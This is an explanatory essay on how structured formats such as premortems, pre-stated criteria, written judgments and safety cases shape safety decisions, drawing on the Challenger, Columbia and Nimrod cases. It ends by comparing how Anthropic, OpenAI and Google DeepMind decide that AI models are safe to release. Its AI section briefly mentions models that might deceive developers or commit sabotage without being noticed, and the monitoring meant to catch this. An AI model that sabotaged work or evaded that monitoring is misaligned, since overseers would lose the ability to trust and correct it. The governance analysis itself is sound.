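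There is a little evidence about what people do after a premortem. In six timed field exercises, 52 army cadets worked in teams, half of which used the premortem and half the standard military way of evaluating a plan. The premortem teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, without taking longer. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports less encouraging results from four studies, in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem reduced their overconfidence, but it also made them blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and they did no more to improve their results. A launch team that did the same might list bad weather and late suppliers but leave out its own analysis.

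In McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, a joint interview with Klein, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the premortem a great idea but guesses that it usually won't cause people to abandon a plan they are about to adopt. He expects them to improve the plan instead. Klein designed the exercise for the beginning of a project, when plans are easier to change. By a readiness review, the team may have spent years on the design, and a premortem could easily become one more item to complete. Klein also co-wrote a paper on the misuse of premortems on Wall Street, which Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis* lists as *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*.

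### Setting the test before seeing the result

A pre-stated criterion is a rule for deciding whether to proceed or stop that the team writes down before it knows the results. The team can still argue about what the criterion should be, but it can't choose one to fit the data.

Suppose that a team runs five independent tests on an unsafe design, and that the design has a 40% chance of passing each one. If the team has to say beforehand which test will count, the design has a 40% chance of passing. If the team can choose its main test after seeing the results, the chance that it will have a pass to present is

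$$1-0.6^5\approx 92\%$$

This can happen without anyone lying, because people may honestly feel after a surprising result that they expected it. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review of research on this feeling, describes it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before the event. A written criterion at least preserves what they thought at the time.

Scientific publishing provides the best measurements because journals, like safety reviewers, have to decide whether evidence is good enough, and authors want their approval. For an ordinary paper, researchers carry out a study, write up the results and then try to persuade a journal to publish it. For a registered report, the journal reviews the question and methods before the study is carried out, and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

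*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the two kinds of paper in psychology by counting how often the results supported each paper's first hypothesis.

| | Ordinary papers | Registered reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 152 | 71 |
| First hypothesis supported | 96% | 44% |

Psychologists can hardly have been right 96% of the time, so the ordinary papers gave readers a false picture. But authors' choices about how to present their data are not the only cause of the gap. Researchers also often leave negative results unpublished, and they may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in sport science, where results supported 54% of all hypotheses in registered reports and 79% in ordinary papers. For first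 hypotheses alone, the figures were 70% and 86%, a difference that could be due to chance because there were only ten registered reports.

Medicine has similar evidence from studies with more at stake. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had publicly registered the main outcome before publication for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

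Other things changed around 2000, and drug companies may have had fewer good heart drugs left to test. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. Without a declared main outcome, almost half of these trials could have reported a success. This is stronger evidence for pre-stated criteria than the fall from 57% to 8%, because it compares results within the same trials.

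Writing a plan down is not always enough. Many psychologists preregister their studies by filing a plan in advance, without a journal's promise to publish the result. When researchers matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, 69% of the first group and 68% of the second had positive results. Researchers also depart from their plans. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study in which just 13% of medical trials reported exactly the outcomes they had registered. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that changes to a trial's main outcome were associated with reporting a significant result.

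The difference is probably that in a registered report, someone else agrees to the criterion and checks whether the authors kept to it. A launch team that writes its own limit and may revise it is closer to ordinary preregistration. Mulloy's launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters was also in writing, and he kept waiving it.

Registered reports move much of the review to the planning stage. At *Cortex*, the journal that introduced them, reviewers rejected 10% at that stage and none after the results were in, compared with about 90% of ordinary papers, according to *Misaligned incentives in mental health research*. In an experiment described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less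 novel.

Unlike a journal, a safety board has to allow for tests that may reveal a danger nobody thought of when they wrote the criterion, so it should be free to stop a launch that has passed. Letting the board approve a launch that has failed is much more dangerous, because the team can then persuade it to disregard the result. A team can also propose a limit it already knows it will meet, so somebody else has to judge whether the limit is strict enough.

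### Writing down a judgment before the discussion

In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman says he is surprised that well-informed groups don't more often begin a meeting by having everyone write their conclusions on a slip of paper. He gives the example of guessing how many coins are in a jar. If people guess separately, their errors partly cancel out, and the average becomes more accurate as more people guess. If they hear each other's guesses, each guess influences the next.

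For $n$ equally good judges whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the average is as accurate as that of this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine board members whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth five independent judges. If talking first raises the correlation to 0.5, they are worth fewer than two.

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich estimated facts such as crime figures. When the students could see each other's answers, their answers became more alike and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. Discussion did improve accuracy in an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, in which 5,180 people in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions alone and then discussed some of them in groups of five. The average of just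 four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's individual answers. This supports having people write down their answers before they discuss them.

Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned the other group members' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. A chair should therefore collect the slips but have the group discuss the reasons before revealing how people voted. If officials in a go/no-go poll all answer the same question in turn, they reveal their votes before the group has discussed the reasons.

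This format takes only a few minutes, but it can't help if all the judges have seen the same misleading summary, because their errors will be correlated before anybody speaks. People may also defend what they have written, so they should be able to revise it after the discussion. The experiments mostly asked members of the public or students for numbers that the researchers could look up, whereas a launch board has no known answer to check against.

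### Scoring the parts before the whole

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony propose a more elaborate version, the Mediating Assessments Protocol, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review). *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* sets out the steps, which begin with dividing the decision into a few separate questions. Analysts work on each question as independently as possible. At the meeting, participants take one question at a time, score it privately, discuss it and score it again. They discuss the decision as a whole only after scoring every question.

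The order matters because people who already have a favourite tend to interpret new information in its favour. *When deciding creates overconfidence* (Boyle, Russo and Kim, 2025) shows that this distortion makes people overconfident in what they choose. Someone who has decided to launch may read an ambiguous valve test as good news. If they score the test before deciding, their preference is less likely to influence the score.

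The case for the protocol comes mainly from research on hiring. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer separately. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues re-analysed decades of studies and estimated a correlation of 0.42 between structured interview scores and later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. This evidence is unusually good because it compares judgments with later outcomes. But structured interviews differ from ordinary ones in several ways, so the separate scoring may account for only part of the improvement. And unlike employers, who can learn from thousands of similar hires, a launch board may never see the same decision twice.

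In a safety review, the board should look at the lowest score and ignore the average, because a strong engine can't make up for a seal that leaks. If nine parts of a rocket score 9 out of 10 and the seals score 2, the average is still 8.3. The protocol also takes a lot of preparation, and a danger that fits none of the chosen questions may get no score.

### Considering the opposite

A reviewer working alone can also try to resist a persuasive story. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The students tended to find fault with the study they disagreed with, and came away with more extreme views. Asking students to be as fair and unbiased as possible made no difference. Most of the bias disappeared among students who were told to ask themselves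 at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

During Columbia's flight, the engineers could usefully have asked, "Would we be looking for faults in the Crater formula if it had predicted a shallow dent instead of a hole through the tile?"

The instruction is easy to give, but nobody else can tell whether a reviewer has followed it. Asking for too many counterarguments may also backfire. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they found the task so hard. A reviewer who struggles to list ten ways a seal could fail might conclude that the seal is safe. Asking for two or three serious ones may work better.

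### Memos instead of slides

In 2004 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, banned slide presentations from his senior team's meetings. A team with a proposal now writes a memo of up to six pages in full prose. Everyone reads it in silence at the start of the meeting, often for about twenty minutes, before discussing it. Two former Amazon executives, Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, describe the change in *Working Backwards* (2021). They say one inspiration was an essay on PowerPoint by Tufte, who criticised the Columbia slide.

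Bezos argued that prose forces writers to show how their points are connected and which matter most, while slides let them leave this out. The silent reading ensures that everyone has read the document, and it prevents people from interrupting on the first page with a question that the fourth page answers. These reasons are sensible, but the direct evidence for them is testimony from people who worked at Amazon and liked the system. Amazon's success is also weak evidence, because the company did many other things differently.

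Experiments on persuasion give some indirect support for written formats. In 1983 Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly found that a speaker's likeability affected people's opinions more when they watched or heard a message than when they read it. Reading may therefore protect a board from a charming presenter. Readers can also go back and check a number, and they decide soon after seeing the evidence, before they forget the statistics.

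But readers of a prose memo can still be swayed by a good story. Bezos himself has called the memos "narratively structured", and a clear sequence of events made one side's case more convincing in Pennington and Hastie's mock trial. The students who overlooked doubtful passages in Green and Brock's experiment were also reading a text. In six pages, a skilled writer can link the facts smoothly, without the gaps between bullet points that could make readers suspicious. That gives the writer an advantage even if the evidence is weak.

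Memos also take a long time to write. Bezos has said that a great one may take a week or more, because the writer needs to show it to colleagues, put it aside and edit it again. Much of that time may go into improving the argument rather than checking it. For a safety review, a memo seems most useful for showing the board the full analysis, including the tests that went badly, but it can't establish what result would have been bad enough to stop the launch.

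### How the formats compare

The rankings in this table are judgments. Evidence ranks higher if researchers compared the format with an alternative, they measured more than people's confidence, and several studies agree. Closeness depends on how much the people and decisions studied resembled those in a real safety review. In both columns, 1 is best.

| Format | Strength of evidence | Closeness to safety decisions | Where the best evidence comes from | Main way it fails |
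| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-stated criteria that others enforce | 1 | 2 | Published psychology papers and large heart trials | The team sets an easy limit or gets a waiver |
| Scoring parts before the whole | 2 | 5 | Job interviews | A good average hides one fatal weakness |
| Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry | 3 | 3 | Students and middle managers working on business cases | People treat the criticism as a performance |
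| Separate written judgments | 4 | 8 | Students and the public estimating facts | Everyone has seen the same misleading summary |
| Premortem | 5 | 1 | Students, and engineers assessing a torpedo upgrade | People list risks but don't act on them |
| Considering the opposite | 6 | 7 | Students judging research on the death penalty | Nobody can tell whether a reviewer did it |
| Authentic dissent | 7 | 6 | Laboratory discussion groups | The decision-maker overrules the dissenter without answering |
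| Memos read in silence | 8 | 4 | Testimony from Amazon | A well-written story hides weak evidence |

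## Do safety cases restrain storytelling or encourage it?

A well-written memo can keep a board from noticing a weak step in an argument. A safety case's author has to write each step separately, with its evidence, so a reviewer can challenge one step without first having to find it in the prose. But the author is also trying to convince someone that a system is safe, and people who set out to do that can usually construct an argument for it.

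### A small example

One common layout for a safety case is called "claims, arguments, evidence". The author splits the top claim into smaller ones and writes an argument for why these, if true, would together be enough to support it. The author splits those claims in the same way until each is small enough to rest on evidence. Many authors draw the result as a diagram, often in a similar scheme called Goal Structuring Notation.

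Nobody wrote a safety case for Challenger's booster joints, but the reasons Thiokol's managers gave in their private caucus fit this layout. The evidence for claim 2 comes from the flight record, not from the caucus.

| Part of the case | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Top claim | Hot gas will not escape through a field joint at tomorrow's launch |
| Argument | Each joint has two rings, and gas can escape only if both fail |
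| Claim 1 | The primary ring will seal |
| Evidence for claim 1 | A ring can lose three times as much rubber as in the worst erosion so far and still seal |
| Claim 2 | If the primary ring fails, the secondary ring will seal |
| Evidence for claim 2 | Gas got past two primary rings on flight 51-C, and the secondary rings held |

Boisjoly's worry about stiff, cold rings is a defeater for claim 1. Even if the evidence about erosion was correct, a ring with plenty of rubber left could still be too stiff to seal. To justify the inference from "has enough rubber" to "will seal in the cold", the managers would have needed evidence about how quickly a real joint seals at around 30°F, and they had none.

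A briefing tends to hide this kind of gap because the presenter gives the facts and leaves listeners to supply the connection. In the slide set *Safety Cases*, the safety engineer Kelly (2011) argues that safety cases are needed partly because it is hard to judge whether an argument is complete when it is implicit and the evidence is scattered. A stated scope could also have given the joints the clear temperature limit they lacked.

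The gap is easy to find once you know how the flight ended. A manager who had never thought about stiffness could have read the same table and seen nothing wrong.

### What the Nimrod case left open

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft refuelled in mid-air, then caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

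The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

When BAE handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot-air pipe, was both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.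 The project team also signed it off and later rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

Parts of the Nimrod safety case were false. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides British military engineers, describes the errors. According to the case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, but that part had neither. The case also described the hot-air pipe as being in use only while the engines started, but crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 operational Nimrods were having a leak every fortnight. If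 the estimate was for a whole aircraft, that many leaks would have required about 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously.

Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected these mistakes, but nobody at their base helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They thought they were documenting what they already knew, so the work became a "tickbox" exercise. The problem extended beyond the air force. An earlier inquiry into a British rail crash had heard that auditors of railway safety cases followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

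Nimrod provides evidence both for and against the format. BAE's reports contained the warning. A reader who counted the open hazards would have found the gap quickly, but the meetings concealed it. However, an outsider could not have learned from any layout of claims and evidence that the fire suppression system didn't exist, and false reassurance that it did could discourage people from thinking further about fire.

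Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them shorter, written in-house with help from the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, thinks the task of proving a system safe leads to confirmation bias. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that people can always find a way to argue that something is safe, and some evidence to support the argument, whether or not it is safe. People whose goal is to prove safety will concentrate on the evidence that helps them and interpret the rest to fit. She expects reviewers to have the same bias.

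She set out her full argument against relying on safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that designers have spent years convincing themselves that their system works, so another document with the same aim adds little. In her view, safety specialists are useful when they try to show that the system is unsafe. Matthew Squair, an engineer, made a similar point on a mailing list for safety engineers. Squair (2014) would put more faith in a safety case if its author had to argue why the system was unsafe. The idea has spread to supporters of safety cases, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that a good case must also look at why a system may be unsafe.

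The death penalty experiment in the previous section gives this advice some support, since students judged studies more fairly when they imagined the opposite result. But a reviewer whose job is to find danger could also be biased towards seeing a system as unsafe. No system is perfectly safe, so the reviewer will always find some danger, and somebody still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

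Leveson also doubts that regulators can review safety cases adequately. On the same mailing list, Leveson (2014) described meeting a European regulator who said he couldn't understand companies' designs in detail. She asked how he could then check their probability calculations, and he had no answer. She added that Norway had about 100 specialists to oversee 105 offshore oil and gas installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

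Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the offshore safety case rules in Britain and Australia, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argues that confirmation bias is the reason those countries put so much emphasis on a regulator who challenges the case. He points out that following detailed rules doesn't prove a system safe either. He also found no source for Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

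Neither is neutral, because Wilkinson was defending rules he had worked on and Leveson promotes her own method of hazard analysis. Their positions are also closer than they sound, because Wilkinson's defence depends on a regulator with the time and skill to challenge every case, and Leveson's staffing figures suggest that some countries won't pay for one.

Leveson says that most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect, but she gives no count. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues searched more systematically for fallacies in three real safety arguments, two about European air traffic and one about burying nuclear waste. They found several kinds, including hasty generalisation and the omission of key evidence. Three cases are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. But the findings suggest that people can follow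 the format carefully and still reason badly.

### Putting a number on confidence

A decision-maker who reads a safety case may reasonably ask how sure to be of the top claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate this for a small piece of a case about whether an AI model could help with cyberattacks. All seven components of the piece had to hold. If they are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires this much confidence in each:

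$$0.95^{1/7}\approx 99.3\%$$

If confidence in each component is 98%, confidence in the whole drops to 87%. Hardly anyone can tell 99.3% confidence from 98%, so the final score depends on a distinction the experts supplying the numbers can't make. There is also little evidence that any of the proposed scoring methods gives trustworthy results when safety engineers use it.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs less subjective with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, compare them and revise them. They used language models in place of the experts, so other people can repeat the exercise, but a repeatable estimate may still be wrong. The researchers found quantification "challenging", and thought much of its value came from the improvements people make to a case while trying to score it.

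A claim is more likely to hold if several separate arguments support it. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. That figure is too high if the arguments share a weakness, as with the two O-rings in Challenger's booster joints, which both stiffened in the cold.

### Writing the doubts into the case

One answer to Leveson is to make authors argue against their own safety cases. In the 2010s John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, developed eliminative argumentation, in which the author lists reasons to doubt the case and then tries to eliminate them. A doubt can be about a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. In the O-ring example, someone could doubt claim 1 because gas had already got past primary rings on two flights, and doubt its evidence because a test ring with rubber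 missing may not behave like a burned one. Boisjoly's point about stiffness is a doubt about the inference.

In this method, the author gains confidence by eliminating doubts and can report it as a count, such as eight out of ten. This avoids false precision, but a trivial doubt counts as much as a fatal one. For example, BAE would have had an excellent score if it had closed every Nimrod hazard except H73, the fatal hazard.

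Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters more systematic. Authors look for them throughout the work and record each one with its answer, much as engineers log hazards. They ask whether each piece of evidence favours the claim over its opposite. They can also write a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false.

A countercase is close to what Leveson wants, although she would not accept an argument for a system's safety as grounds for certifying it. It also addresses a problem with the O-ring table, because a reviewer who must argue that the joint will leak has to think of a way it could.

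The search for defeaters can still become a ritual. Authors can fill the record with defeaters they know how to answer, and they can't list doubts that nobody has thought of. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. If so, the best an author can do is give the case to somebody with different biases. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend challengers from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws.

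They also suggest prioritising defeaters by how likely each one is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much effort it would take to resolve. This is sensible when time is short, although a team under pressure could use the last criterion to put off the hardest doubt until after the launch.

### Carrying the method over to AI

The cyberattack case that Barrett and colleagues studied is an inability argument, which means it argues that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. Its top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on two further claims, that the model would give attackers no realistic help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

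Feakins and colleagues criticise the template this comes from for attaching evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. A safety case is supposed to supply that argument. Without it, a reader has to guess why a set of test results would rule out attacks that nobody has yet thought of.

Their larger complaint is that AI developers tend to wait until a model is finished, then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers argue from the decisions they made throughout the design, and test flights are only one part of the argument. Critics have sometimes dismissed safety cases in general because they are written at the end of development. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject that premise, but it does describe many of the AI cases and Nimrod's, which came decades after the aircraft was designed.

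By then, fixing a problem is expensive. The engineer Tim Kelly, whose article on the subject Haddon-Cave recommends, warns of the "apologetic safety case", in which a team unwilling to redesign the system argues that "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". AI developers can't specify beforehand everything a model will be able to do, so they will probably have to rely more than aircraft engineers do on tests of the finished model. But they can still decide before training which results would make them change their plans.

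Some AI researchers would rather do without safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt argues that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is meant to collect evidence of risk throughout development. They add that British military engineers keep reassessing a system until it goes out of service.

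That is a fair account of how safety cases should work. Greenblatt seems to worry about what a developer will do with one in practice, and the Nimrod case was also a product of the British military system. Buhl and colleagues are more hopeful, because outsiders can check an explicit argument. A developer with a safety case has to explain why following its own safety policy keeps the risk acceptable, not just report that it did so. Outside researchers have already reviewed a safety case by Google DeepMind in this way.

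The sources disagree to a lesser extent about pictures. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to show executives their level of confidence visually, where possible, because many executives have limited technical backgrounds. Haddon-Cave has seen safety case diagrams that were "yards long" and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". A simple picture showing the main doubts might satisfy both, but an executive who sees only a reassuring colour is no better informed than Columbia's managers were after their three-minute summary.

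### Whether safety cases work

There seems to be no controlled study showing that people make better decisions with a safety case than with the same evidence in another form. Habli and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the method, say nobody has settled whether safety cases are effective or worth their considerable cost.

The available evidence is mostly opinion. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but many practitioners have built careers on them. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. The rules led some organisations to think about their operations in such a structured way for the first time. That benefit is believable and doesn't depend on anybody reading the finished document. The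 review also found that some companies questioned whether the benefit justified the expense.

Comparing industries doesn't settle whether safety cases work better than detailed rules. Leveson points out that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme rely on detailed rules and have excellent records. Wilkinson answers that one navy with a few classes of submarine can write rules for all of them, while oil companies operate many kinds of installation, often with unique designs. Both may be right, in which case the better method depends on how similar the systems are. AI models change quickly, which favours a flexible method like the safety case but also leaves reviewers with less experience to judge the arguments by.

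It would take far too long to get an answer from accident records. Suppose safety cases halve the rate of major accidents, from one per 1,000 installation-years to one per 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 47,000 installation-years with safety cases and as many without. Norway has 105 offshore installations, so collecting the data there for just one of the two groups would take almost 450 years.

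Habli and colleagues note that most other safety activities also lack evidence, so the lack of evidence for safety cases is not a reason to prefer slides.

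## How do AI developers decide that a model is safe enough to use or release?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise to write down why a highly capable model is safe enough before they rely on it or sell it. They have to decide about both internal use and public release, because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. Staff may use a model for weeks to write code and run experiments before it is released. At all three companies, the company's own executives, boards or committees make the final decision.

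### Anthropic: from safety levels to strong arguments

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. It was built around AI Safety Levels and listed the specific protections that more dangerous models would need. In principle, an outsider could compare such a list with what the company had done.

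Anthropic has moved in stages away from specifying tests and protections in advance. In October 2024 it stopped predefining its tests and instead required a case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy and dropped the lists of protections for future models, which it had come to regard as "overly rigid". Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, describes what a developer should be able to argue. For example, if a company relies heavily on a model that could plausibly deceive it, the developer should make a "strong argument" that the model won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more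 likely.

Anthropic lists the evidence that an argument for a model's safety would probably need, including monitoring and tests of whether the model could commit sabotage unnoticed. It doesn't say which results would make the argument too weak. The company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

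The rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now recommends the strong arguments for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to providing them alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises that if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument, and that if all its competitors have strong precautions, it will match them.

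Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its assessment of the catastrophic risks of its models. Internal experts write it, and colleagues review it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

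The one exception concerns the "marginal risk" argument, that a model adds little to the danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If this argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust have to approve the report. The extra check is sensible because a company could use the argument to justify doing almost anything its competitors do. But the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes deciding whether the argument played a major role.

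The same officer also proposes changes to the policy, with the chief executive. Anthropic has some checks on this concentration of power. The board approves policy changes, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews compliance with only the main procedures. Power criticised this kind of audit for checking the system instead of the work. A Risk Report must be externally reviewed only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version also leaves out important information, although the Trust can ask for a review at any time.

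A Risk Report is also not quite a go/no-go document, because Anthropic can release a new model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of its risks.

### OpenAI: advice that leadership can reject

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open a new route to such harm. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and also while developing a Critical one.

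Staff run automated tests on a model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. Scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold are set beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can weigh all the evidence and doesn't have to follow the test scores. If it decides the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate.

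The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone they appoint), who can reject it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. NASA's administrator used a similar power to launch Discovery in 2006, and explained the decision to reporters the same day. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning and promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it doesn't specifically promise to tell the public when leadership has overruled the group.

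On 28 September 2026, OpenAI described a stricter process for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's Chinese news summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the document's author writes a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior research and safety leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

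A veto is a much stricter rule than a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each approve 90% of safe runs and 50% of unsafe ones, and judge independently.

| Rule | Safe runs approved | Unsafe runs approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two of the three must agree | 97% | 50% |
| Any one can veto | 73% | 12.5% |

The real effect would be smaller, because colleagues who have read the same document tend to make the same mistakes. The written dissent could help, since it gives the reviewers a second account of the risk. OpenAI said it was still putting these guidelines into practice.

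It is less clear who does the groundwork for these decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Google DeepMind and the comparison

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. The company tests models for early signs that they are approaching one. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case before releasing it, and for some risks before using it widely inside the company. The decision goes to corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council. The framework is less specific than the other two about which person makes the final decision.

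| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the argument | Internal experts | Internal teams | Internal teams |
| Who challenges it | Colleagues, and sometimes outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group; for training runs, the author of a written dissent | Internal review bodies |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the group's advice | Corporate governance bodies |
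| Who else can stop it | Board and Trust, when marginal risk plays a major role | The board; for training runs, any senior reviewer | Not clearly stated |
| What is fixed in advance | Thresholds and the kind of argument needed | Thresholds, indicative test scores and the kinds of safeguard | Thresholds and early-warning tests |
| What the public sees | Redacted Risk Reports and system cards | System cards and summaries of safeguards | Model cards and safety framework reports |

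OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model, Anthropic weighs risks against benefits, and Google DeepMind asks whether the risk is acceptable. None of the three sets a general level of residual risk above which it would refuse to release a model. A NASA official deciding on a launch also has to use judgment, but can check the wind speed against a numerical limit.

### What the law requires them to write down

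California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 2027.

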